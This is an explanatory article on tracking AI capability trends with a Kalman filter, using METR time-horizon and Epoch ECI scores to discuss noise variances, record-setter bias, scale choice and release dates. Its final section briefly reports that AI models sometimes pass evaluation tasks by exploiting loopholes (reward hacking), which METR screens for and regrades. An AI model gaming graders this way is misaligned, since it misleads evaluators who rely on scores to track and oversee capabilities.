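# Tracking an AI capability trend with a Kalman filter, and how wrong noise settings distort its forecasts

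## The problem: separating progress from measurement noise

A Kalman filter uses a series of imperfect measurements to estimate a quantity that nobody can observe directly. Navigators use it to locate ships and spacecraft, and economists use it to find slow trends in noisy statistics. The filter forecasts each measurement in turn, then corrects its estimate by a fraction of the forecast error. That fraction depends on two variances the analyst has to supply, one for the noise in the measurements and one for unpredictable changes in the quantity itself. In AI forecasting, the quantity is the capability of leading AI systems and the measurements are their test scores.

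A result from February 2026 shows why the two variances matter. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert around 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had managed tasks of about five hours. Cotra had forecast in January that the best AI model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called such forecasts "much too conservative". Yet the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate, the range of values reasonably compatible with the test results, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

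Forecasts from these two scores depend on how much of the jump was progress. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, reports that METR's trend line doubles about every four months. At that pace, five hours would have grown to 7.7 hours by the time Opus 4.6 appeared. If the whole excess over 7.7 hours was noise and the old pace continues, the figure a year later is about 62 hours. If the jump was all real and set a new pace of one doubling every two months, the figure a year later is about 770 hours.

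### Noise, variance and random walks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score measures an ability that nobody sees directly, which statisticians call a latent capability, and it can change even when the ability doesn't. This happened on a small scale when METR switched to a larger task suite in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimates for 14 existing AI models shifted somewhat, even though the models themselves had not changed. Most of the new estimates stayed within their earlier confidence intervals.

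Capability grows by multiplication, so it helps to count in doublings, with the base-2 logarithm of the task length in hours. One hour is 0 on this scale, two hours is 1, eight hours is 3 and half an hour is −1. An error of one unit means the measured task length is double or half the true one.

The variance of an error is the average of its square. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and it gives the typical size of the error in the original units. When independent errors are summed, their variances add but their standard deviations do not. Errors that add up many small independent influences tend to follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which about 68% of values fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two. If the true level is eight hours and the measurement error, counted in doublings, has a variance of 1, roughly two scores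 in three will fall between 4 and 16 hours, and 19 in 20 between 2 and 32 hours.

A random walk is a quantity that moves by a random amount at each step, starting from its current value. These shocks accumulate, so after twelve steps the variance of its position is twelve times that of a single step. If it also moves by a fixed amount at each step, it is a random walk with drift.

Later scores help separate progress from noise, because a shock to the trend carries over to later releases, while a measurement error affects only one score. If Opus 4.6 scored high because capability had jumped, later AI models should score high too. If it was lucky with its tasks, that luck should not carry over to the next release's score. One score isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so a forecaster who has to decide before the next release can only weigh the two by how common each kind of movement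 is.

### Two measures of AI capability

The 12-hour figure is a time horizon, a measure that Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, an average on the logarithmic scale that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. When METR lacks reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. Each AI model then attempts every task six times independently, for around a thousand runs in all.

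Next METR fits a success curve for each AI model separately. In the form that follows from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the curve is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (L / h)^β)

where L is the length of the task for a human, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When L equals h the fraction is one half, which is why h is the 50% time horizon. With h at five hours and β at 1, for example, the AI model succeeds on 80% of tasks that take 1.25 hours and on 20% of tasks that take 20 hours.

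AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, opens with METR's estimate of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This figure describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI model can work unattended. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The measured horizon therefore depends a good deal on which tasks are in the suite, and long ones are scarce. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that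 those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that a benchmark can't rank two AI models if both score 0% or both score 100%. Every benchmark has this problem sooner or later. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to an instrument that responds only within a certain range. According to the paper, questions of similar difficulty make the benchmark sensitive over a narrow range, while varying the difficulty widens the range but leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the scores noisier.

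Epoch's answer is to join many benchmarks on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which according to Epoch AI's *Overview* combines 41 of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

An AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As the ECI rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI separates AI models in that range much better. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5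 at 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so any trend over time in the ECI comes from the scores.

The two measures are more alike than they look. On a logarithmic scale, METR's success curve has the same shape as Epoch's, with the horizon as the capability and human time as the difficulty. Both belong to item response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners developed to compare students who sat different exams. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) emphasises that human time anchors METR's version to something outside the test, whereas Epoch has to infer difficulty from the scores. The results still agree fairly well. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found that a straight-line relation with their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in log time horizons.

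Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully capture what an AI model can do. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images. A filter that tracks one number has the same limitation, so it will treat some of this specialisation as noise.

### Two equations

The simplest useful description of such a series takes two lines. In words:

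score = trend + observation noise

next trend = trend + drift + process noise

In symbols, with yₜ for the score in month t, xₜ for the trend and d for the drift:

yₜ = xₜ + eₜ, where eₜ is normal with average 0 and variance R

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + d + wₜ, where wₜ is normal with average 0 and variance Q

Statisticians call a pair of equations like this a state-space model, where the "state" is whatever the second equation tracks. The textbook chapter *State Space Models* applies the same pair to global temperature. It treats land and sea readings as two noisy measurements of one underlying temperature, which follows a random walk with drift.

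R is the variance of the whole gap between a score and the trend at that date, so it includes real differences between AI models as well as measurement error. The equations also assume that the errors are independent, which is false if, for example, METR's human times are all too long. An error like that shifts every horizon together but has little effect on the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that doubling times varied far less than the horizons themselves.

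As a running example, suppose that one AI model comes out each month, the drift is 0.25 doublings a month (one doubling every four months, as on METR's trend line), R = 1, and Q = 0.05. This R is a round number but not an unreasonable one, because a standard deviation of one doubling gives a 95% interval 3.9 doublings wide, close to the 3.6 for Opus 4.6. With this Q, the trend typically strays from its expected path by about 0.22 doublings, or 17%, in a month.

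With these settings, comparing each score with the previous one reveals little about the trend. The month-to-month change in score has a variance of Q + 2R = 2.05, because each score has its own measurement error, and only 0.05 of that comes from the trend. The new AI model scores lower than the previous one in 43% of months, although the trend falls in only 13%.

How unusual the jump to Opus 4.6 looks also depends on the assumed noise. Going from five hours to 12 is 1.26 doublings, and the drift over two and a half months accounts for 0.63 of them. If the measurement noise variance R is 1, a change at least that large would happen about one time in three, so there is little to explain. If the scores were exact and only the trend could vary randomly, it would happen about one time in 28.

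### The straight line and the joined dots

Most forecasters do not choose R and Q explicitly, but two common practices set them implicitly. The first is to fit a straight line. This sets Q to zero, which removes the noise from the second equation, so the trend rises by exactly d every month and every departure of a score from the line has to be observation noise. METR fits a line by regressing the logarithm of the horizon on release date, as *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* describes. Epoch AI also fits a line, which climbs 14 ECI points a year for the best AI models since September 2024.

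Fitting a straight line to the trend is reasonable. METR compared alternatives on AI models from 2019 to March 2025 and found that steady exponential growth, which is a straight line on the logarithmic scale, fitted much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. If the trend's slope had varied a lot, the data would not have looked so straight for six years. But a single line can't capture a change in slope. Before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, the ECI of the best AI models was rising by only 6 points a year, and Epoch AI had to fit a separate line to that period. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. Fitting two lines works well enough in hindsight, but it doesn't help a forecaster allow for the next change in slope.

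The other habit is to treat each new record score as the exact state of the art. This amounts to setting R = 0, which assumes that scores contain no measurement noise and that every change in slope is a real change of pace. In Epoch's figures, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, GPT-5 Pro 150.3 in October and Gemini 3 Pro 153.1 in November. Connecting these points implies that progress ran at under 2 points a year for two months and then at 24 points a year for six weeks. But the 90% intervals for the last two scores, roughly 149 to 152 and 151 to 155, overlap, so measurement noise may explain much of the apparent acceleration.

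A Kalman filter can fall anywhere between fitting a straight line and following the latest score, depending on the signal-to-noise ratio q, which is Q divided by R. At q = 0 the filter reproduces the straight line, and each new score moves it less than the last one did. As R shrinks towards zero, q grows without limit and the estimate jumps to every new score. In the running example q is 0.05, and once the filter has settled, it moves its estimate by one fifth of the gap between each new score and its forecast. If such a filter had forecast 7.7 hours for Opus 4.6, the score of 12 hours would have been 0.64 doublings above the forecast, and one fifth of that gap would have raised the estimate to about 8.4 hours.

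Rudolf Kalman published the method in 1960, though Thorvald Thiele and Peter Swerling had devised similar procedures earlier. If the equations are linear, the noise is normal, and the equations and variances are correct, no other estimate has a smaller average squared error, according to *Performance of the Kalman Filter and Smoother for Benchmark Studies* (2025). The filter became well known through the Apollo programme. Unpredictable forces pushed the spacecraft off its planned path, and the instruments on board gave only noisy readings at irregular intervals, according to the textbook chapter *State Space Models*. Another textbook chapter, *Kalman filtering*, says that econometricians have used the filter since Harvey and Pierse's work of 1984 to estimate quantities that can't be measured directly, such as the trend and the cycle in an economic series. No published study appears to have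 applied a Kalman filter to a series of AI capability scores. The closest, *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026), uses a variant to track the health of a deployed AI agent.

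## Preparing the series: scale, choice of AI models and dates

The trend equation adds the same drift d and a shock of the same variance Q every month, whatever the level of capability. A filter therefore needs a scale on which progress comes in roughly equal steps and measurement errors are about the same size at every level. A scale in hours has neither property. In the running example, a month's drift of 0.25 doublings is an increase of 19%, which adds 11 minutes to a one-hour horizon but three hours to a 16-hour one. A measurement that is one doubling too high is off by one hour at a one-hour horizon and by 16 hours at a 16-hour one. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the drift is 0.25 and the error is 1 at both horizons.

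### Logarithms, logits and abilities

If all of METR's human times are off by the same factor, every score measured in doublings shifts by the same amount. ErnestScribbler estimated that such an error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, in either direction, but could not rule out an error that varies with task difficulty. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, the human times for those tasks would be too short, which would compress the top of the scale and could change the doubling time.

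Any logarithm base works, as long as R and Q are converted to match. Epoch AI uses natural logarithms for time horizons, and one doubling is 0.69 natural units. In those units, R = 1 becomes 0.48 and Q = 0.05 becomes 0.024. Their ratio q stays at 0.05, so the filter gives each new score the same weight as before.

Percentage scores need a different transformation, because they cannot go above 100. The usual remedy is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

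logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. Going from 90% to 99% therefore raises the logit by 2.4, while going from 50% to 59% raises it by 0.36. If capability rises steadily and the score is an S-shaped logistic function of capability, the logit rises in a straight line.

Guessing and faulty questions narrow a benchmark's usable range of scores. On a multiple-choice test with four options, an AI model that knows nothing scores about 25%, and if 5% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%. For WeirdML, Epoch AI subtracted the guessing rate from each score and divided the result by the gap between that rate and the highest attainable score. The same adjustment would turn a score of 60% on the multiple-choice test into 50%.

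A score of exactly 100% is harder to handle because its logit is infinite. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, lowered such scores to 99.9%, which has a logit of 6.9. Lowering them to 99% would have given 4.6, and the data provide little basis for choosing between the two. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports the same problem in Epoch's index. Measurement error also grows near the ceiling, so it is safer to drop a benchmark from the series before AI models reach the top of it.

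That leaves a short series. One way to lengthen it is item response theory, which estimates the abilities of AI models and the difficulties of questions together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, all questions have the same slope, so one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question.

Because ability and difficulty share a scale, AI models that took different tests can be compared as long as the tests overlap. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, the index therefore keeps old, saturated benchmarks such as GSM8K and HellaSwag, which extend the series back in time. However, each AI model's estimated ability also depends on the results of all the others. A new benchmark or fitting method can change the scores of AI models that nobody has retested. Epoch has already changed its method once, as Barry (2026) describes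 in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. An analyst should therefore take the whole series from one dated download and never append new scores to an old file.

For a trend over several years, the choice is between log time horizon and an estimated ability. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that the horizon may add little information beyond plain accuracy on METR's tasks. The horizon does have a unit that people understand, but its usefulness depends on human time being a good stand-in for difficulty.

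### Human time and difficulty

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI models by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line from log human time to AI difficulty with one spline shared by all 26 AI models. A spline is a smooth curve that can bend, though this one could not turn downwards. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each AI model and found no improvement.

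The shared spline is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a typical half-hour task in the suite is hardly more difficult for an AI model than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. To check this, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families and predicted their outcomes from the rest. The spline's average error was smaller than the straight line's on all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest models.

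A bend like this could badly mislead a filter. Suppose that between 2 and 30 minutes, each doubling of task length adds only a quarter as much difficulty as it does elsewhere. Suppose also that ability grows at a constant pace, which doubles the horizon every four months outside that range. Within the range, the horizon then doubles every month. AI models cover the 3.9 doublings from 2 to 30 minutes in about four months instead of 16, even though their ability is growing no faster than before.

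A filter with a fixed drift of 0.25 doublings a month would treat this as a run of large upward shocks. A filter that also tracks the slope would start to raise its slope estimate towards one doubling a month. If the estimate had reached that rate by the time the horizon was 30 minutes, the filter would forecast a horizon of about 2,000 hours a year later, when the actual figure would be four hours.

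The problem mostly does not affect METR's published series, because METR fits a straight line, which cannot follow the bend. Each estimate also draws on an AI model's results across the whole suite, so a bend in one part of the range has little influence on it. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimated abilities against METR's log horizons, a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. METR's published numbers therefore work well as an ability scale marked in doublings, even where "4 minutes" or "15 minutes" poorly describes what an AI model can do. The horizons that Nguyen and Fithian recomputed describe task length better, but they contain the bend, so they are a worse input for a filter.

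Converting forecasts back to hours remains a weak point. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, so a forecast of a 200-hour horizon assumes that difficulty keeps rising in a straight line well beyond that length. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why it should.

### Unequal intervals

A more general objection is that no scale of AI capability has equal intervals. Benchmarks can show that one AI model is better than another, but the size of the gap depends on the scale. Suppose horizons measured six months apart are 2, 4 and 8 hours. Counted in doublings from one hour, they are 1, 2 and 3, so progress is steady. In hours, the second step is twice as large as the first, so progress is accelerating. If real capability were proportional to the square root of the number of doublings, the values would be 1, 1.41 and 1.73, and progress would be slowing. All three scales rank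 the AI models in the same order, and we cannot tell from the scores which scale is right.

Item response theory produces definite intervals only because the analyst has assumed a particular S-shaped curve, and other curves may fit the scores about as well. Even in the Rasch model, equal steps are equal only in the odds of answering test questions correctly, and they need not be equal in anything a forecaster cares about. Steady progress will also appear to speed up when newer benchmarks enter the index if they separate AI models more sharply than older ones did and the fitted curve does not fully correct for the difference.

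Two results suggest that this is a practical problem. Zhu built a capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores to measure how fast the price of a given level of AI ability was falling. Ten benchmarks linked older AI models to newer ones, and an audit flagged six of them because their questions might have leaked into training data. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of AI models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but under two of Zhu's three treatments of measurement error, it roughly halved the estimated contribution of rising capability to the fall in price.

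The other comes from METR's change of task suite in January 2026. METR (2026) reports that the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because estimates for old AI models went down and those for recent ones went up. In the filter, this raises d from 0.18 to 0.23 doublings a month. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, or 0.63 doublings. A series that switched from the old suite to the new one between two releases could contain a jump of that size even if AI models had not improved.

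Claims about changes of pace should name the scale used. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports an estimate based on Anthropic's AECI benchmark scores. The estimate shows that those scores rose faster, but we can't tell from them whether capability in some wider sense also sped up by 1.9 times.

The objection matters less for forecasting. If the measured time horizon passes 16 hours in March, it also passes 4 doublings from one hour in March, because changing the scale doesn't change the date. A forecast that names a measure and a threshold can therefore be right or wrong whatever the scale. The filter can work without "true" intervals, as long as past progress on the chosen scale was steady enough to extrapolate and the noise was roughly constant. An analyst can check both conditions against the data. Log time horizon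 has a decent record on them up to 16 hours, but they may not hold beyond that.

### Which AI models to include

The next step is to choose which model releases count as observations of the trend. For its April 2026 study of whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI prepared each capability measure in four ways, and its broad conclusions held in all four. A filter is more sensitive to this choice than Epoch's fitted curves were, because it relies on assumptions about the error in every observation.

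Epoch's default, which METR has also used, keeps only record-setters: AI models that scored higher than everything before them. This seems natural to anyone interested in the state of the art, but it favours lucky scores. Suppose five AI models are equally capable and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. The highest of five draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the middle. The winner's score is therefore about 0.58 doublings too high, which is 50% in hours. The overstatement grows with the number of contenders and in proportion to the noise:

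| Equally capable AI models | Overstatement with standard deviation 0.5 | Overstatement with standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 doublings (22% in hours) | 0.56 doublings (48%) |
| 5 | 0.58 doublings (50%) | 1.16 doublings (124%) |
| 10 | 0.77 doublings (70%) | 1.54 doublings (191%) |
| 20 | 0.93 doublings (91%) | 1.87 doublings (265%) |

Real contenders are not equally capable, so the bias in actual data is probably smaller. A constant bias would raise the whole series without changing its slope. Even if the number of contenders rose from five to ten within a year, the bias would grow by only 0.19 doublings at the lower noise level, compared with three doublings of drift. An increase in noise is more serious. If the standard deviation rose from 0.5 to 1 as AI models became too capable for the test to measure well, the bias with five contenders would grow by 0.58 doublings, which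 would look like progress.

Keeping only record scores does more damage to the noise estimate. Scores in the running example fall in 43% of months, but a series of records never falls, so estimating R from it would give too small a value. Suppose one AI model scores one doubling too high. At 0.25 doublings a month, the trend needs four months to catch up. Most releases in between will fail to set a record, so the series will omit the scores that would have shown the high one to be a fluke.

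The list of records also depends on the scale. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the ECI with 166, while Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. On a version of the index that covers only software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, so a record-only series on that scale would leave Astra out.

Epoch's alternative was to use the main numbered AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants. This suits a filter better because the AI models are chosen by name, regardless of score. The trend then describes a typical flagship from three leading companies, which is somewhat less capable than the best AI model available, and R has to account for the real differences between the companies. Some selection by score remains, since companies see their own test results before they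 decide what to release and what to call it.

The other two data sets have a value for every day. One carries the current record forward until a new AI model beats it, and the other draws a straight line between successive records. Epoch included the straight-line version so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. Neither is suitable for a Kalman filter. A record that stands for 60 days appears in the carried-forward series 60 times with the same error, but the filter treats those errors as independent. With R = 1, it would give their average an error variance of 1/60, when it is actually 1. In the straight-line version, the value for any day between two records depends on the later record's score, which was not yet known that day, so a test of past forecasts would use future data.

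When forecasting a record, such as the longest horizon that METR will have reported by December, it is still better to estimate the trend from named releases and then add an allowance for the good luck that a record score tends to contain. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. Some of that excess is probably progress, but a score that is both a record and above trend is more likely than most to contain good luck.

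METR's data are already partly selected. When it changed task suites, METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 AI models, leaving out some because they had been far from the frontier when they were released. Of the 14, 11 had set records. An analyst can't undo this selection, but can keep all the remaining scores for flagship releases, including the disappointing ones.

### Dates and gaps

Each score has at least two dates, the day the company released the AI model and the day the tester published the result. The series should use the release date, because the trend describes what was available at the time. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and it added Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, on 3 February 2026. Using the publication date would place that score more than two months late, long enough for the trend to rise by half a doubling.

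The publication date still matters for testing the filter on past data. A forecaster working on 1 January 2026 did not have METR's score for Gemini 3 Pro, so a fair test has to withhold it until February. When a late score arrives, the analyst inserts it at the model's release date and reruns the filter from there. A fair test also has to use the scores as they stood before any later revision. METR corrected a calculation mistake in March 2026 that affected its measurements, so earlier forecasts started from slightly different numbers.

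Releases also come in clusters. METR added GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Claude Opus 4.1 on a single day in August 2025. When two flagships come out in the same month, the filter can correct its estimate twice without moving the trend forward in between. Averaging the two scores and halving R gives the same result if their errors are independent and equally large. Taking the higher score would bring back the record-setter bias, which is 0.56 doublings for two equally capable AI models with R = 1. AI models not meant to compete at the frontier, such as gpt-oss-120b, should be left out, because averaging that model's score with GPT-5's would wrongly lower the trend.

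In other months no model is released, and the filter can skip the correction. For each such month, it adds d to its estimate and Q to the variance of the estimate's error. After three empty months in the running example, the estimate is 0.75 doublings higher and its error variance has grown by 0.15. Filling the gap with the previous score, or with a point on a line between its neighbours, would invent a measurement. Rounding release dates to the nearest month does little harm by comparison, because it moves a score by at most half a month, or 0.125 doublings of drift, while the typical measurement error is one doubling.

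Skipping a month with no score works as long as the score is missing for reasons unrelated to its value. METR's limited capacity is a fairly harmless reason. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable AI models, and names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a horizon. But METR also publishes only estimates it trusts, and it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable. If an AI model has no score because it was too good for the test, the gap is itself evidence of progress, and a filter that skips the month will keep its old drift and underestimate the trend. An ordinary Kalman filter can't use "more than 16 hours" as an entry because it needs a number. For those months an analyst needs a measure that can still score such AI models, which at present probably means the ECI.

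## Estimating how noisy each score is

The observation noise variance R covers both measurement error and real differences between AI models. The same AI model would have scored differently on another set of tasks, or on a second attempt at the same ones, and two flagships that come out in the same week are rarely equally capable. If these two kinds of deviation are independent, their variances add:

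R = measurement variance + between-model variance

A published confidence interval covers only measurement variance, and usually not all of it. With unlimited tasks and runs, METR's intervals would shrink to zero, but the AI models would still fall above and below the trend.

### From a confidence interval to a variance

About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so a 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide. For time horizons the width has to be in doublings, which gives

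standard deviation = log₂(upper limit / lower limit) / 3.92

The limits for Claude Opus 4.6 are 5.3 and 66 hours. Their ratio is 12.5, or 3.64 doublings, so the standard deviation is 0.93 and the variance is 0.86. In the table below, the intervals up to Claude Opus 4.5 are those METR published with its new task suite in January 2026.

| AI model | 95% interval | Standard deviation (doublings) | Variance |
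|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 to 106 minutes | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| o3 | 74 to 201 minutes | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 117 to 480 minutes | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 to 729 minutes | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 to 66 hours | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8.5 to 55 hours | 0.69 | 0.47 |

The variance for Opus 4.6 is about six times the variance for o3. A Kalman filter can use a different R for each score, so the variances don't need to be averaged.

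For a 90% interval, such as those Epoch AI publishes, the standard deviation is the interval's width divided by 3.29. Gemini 3 Pro's interval of roughly 151 to 155 on the ECI gives a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which is about one month of progress at 14 points a year. In the running example, GPT-5's error on METR's scale equals two months of drift, and Opus 4.6's equals almost four.

The conversion assumes that the error is symmetric, which it isn't for the strongest AI models. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, and the interval extends 1.2 doublings below that and 2.5 above. Dividing each side by 1.96 gives a standard deviation of 0.60 doublings downwards and 1.25 upwards. A single value of 0.93 overstates the chance that the true horizon is far below 12 hours and understates the chance that it is far above. Moving the score to the middle of the interval, which is 18.7 hours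 on the logarithmic scale, would make the error symmetric, but this seems hard to justify because most of the alternative analyses that METR has tried for Opus 4.6 gave a figure below 12 hours.

The skew arises because few tasks are this long. Cotra counts 19 software tasks in the suite that are estimated to take a human more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, so few were left to show the limit of its ability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes an interview in which METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing one task could have moved the original estimate of 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20.

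The narrower interval for Claude Mythos Preview is not a reason to trust its score more. The upper limit of 55 hours depends on the assumed shape of the success curve, because the suite still had no tasks longer than about 30 hours. METR added the model in May 2026, on the same day as its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

### Noise near a ceiling

Percentage scores have a similar problem close to 100%. If an AI model answers n independent questions and has a probability p of getting each one right, the variance of its score is p(1 − p)/n. The logit stretches the scale around that score by a factor of 1/(p(1 − p)). Stretching a scale multiplies variances by the square of the factor, so

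variance of the logit ≈ 1 / (n p (1 − p))

With 200 questions, the standard deviation of the logit is 0.14 at a score of 50%, 0.32 at 95% and 0.71 at 99%. The variance at 99% is 25 times the variance at 50%, and reducing it to the same level would take about 5,000 questions. The variance is so high at 99% because that score means only two mistakes, so one more would lower the logit from 4.6 to 4.2 and one fewer would raise it to 5.3.

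Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can legitimately reach. Lee reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, contain errors, so scores much above 93% are impossible without cheating. Leading AI models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. On a 200-question test with the same share of faulty questions, the formula gives a score of 92% a standard deviation of 0.26. But 92% is 98.4% of the attainable maximum, and rescaling the score to that maximum raises the standard deviation to about 1.3. The approximation also starts to fail at that point, because an upward error of one standard deviation would take the raw score past its maximum. Keeping R constant as scores approach the maximum would therefore give the least informative scores far too much weight.

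### Tasks and repeated runs

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by resampling the data. It draws task families at random from the suite, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. Some tasks come up several times in a draw and others not at all. METR refits the success curve to each draw and takes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval. The interval therefore reflects both chance in which tasks are in the suite and random variation between runs.

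Most of the variance comes from the tasks. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The standard deviation for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.90 doublings to 0.54, cutting the variance by almost two thirds. METR found more evidence of this in March 2026, when it left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but the one for Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of machine learning research tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 always completed and Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR concluded that a small number of tasks can have this much influence.

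Repeating runs on the same tasks removes only part of the noise in a score, because success rates also vary between tasks. The tasks near GPT-5's horizon, for example, split about evenly into constant success, constant failure and mixed results. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on each mixed task. Its success rate then varies between tasks with a variance of 0.167, and chance in a single run adds 0.083, for a total of 0.25 per task. Six runs per task reduce the variance from chance to 0.014 and the total to 0.18. Even unlimited runs would leave 0.167. Spreading the same number of runs over six times as many tasks, with one run each, would cut the variance of the average score by 77%, although writing the extra tasks would cost much more.

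Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole suite in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. If METR's fitted probabilities were right and runs were independent, all of an AI model's runs on a task should agree in about 60% of cases. They agree in 83%. Treating a thousand runs as a thousand independent observations will therefore make R much too small.

### Scaffolds and infrastructure

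An AI model works on METR's tasks through a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages the steps of the interaction. A different scaffold can produce a different score. METR's move from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, provided a rare measurement of this effect. METR ran five AI models on the old tasks with both:

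| AI model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +0.08 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −0.10 |

The average squared change is 0.13. Each change is the difference between two scores, so if both have the same variance, each contributes half, or about 0.07. METR also ran three AI models on the new tasks with both systems, and the same calculation gives only 0.01. These figures include random variation from rerunning the tasks as well as the effect of the software, so these two sources together add little variance compared with task sampling.

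The effect was partly systematic. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, which METR thinks had a slightly better scaffold for them. METR has also tested two commercial scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, and found no significant differences.

### Grading errors and the choice of curve

Some runs receive the wrong grade. The scoring program may contain a mistake, or the AI model may pass by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task (reward hacking). METR searches for suspicious runs by hand, with keywords and with language models, and several people review the flagged runs before METR changes a grade. In its January update, METR also removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and rewrote the definitions of 40 more, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to reward-hack or the scoring was faulty.

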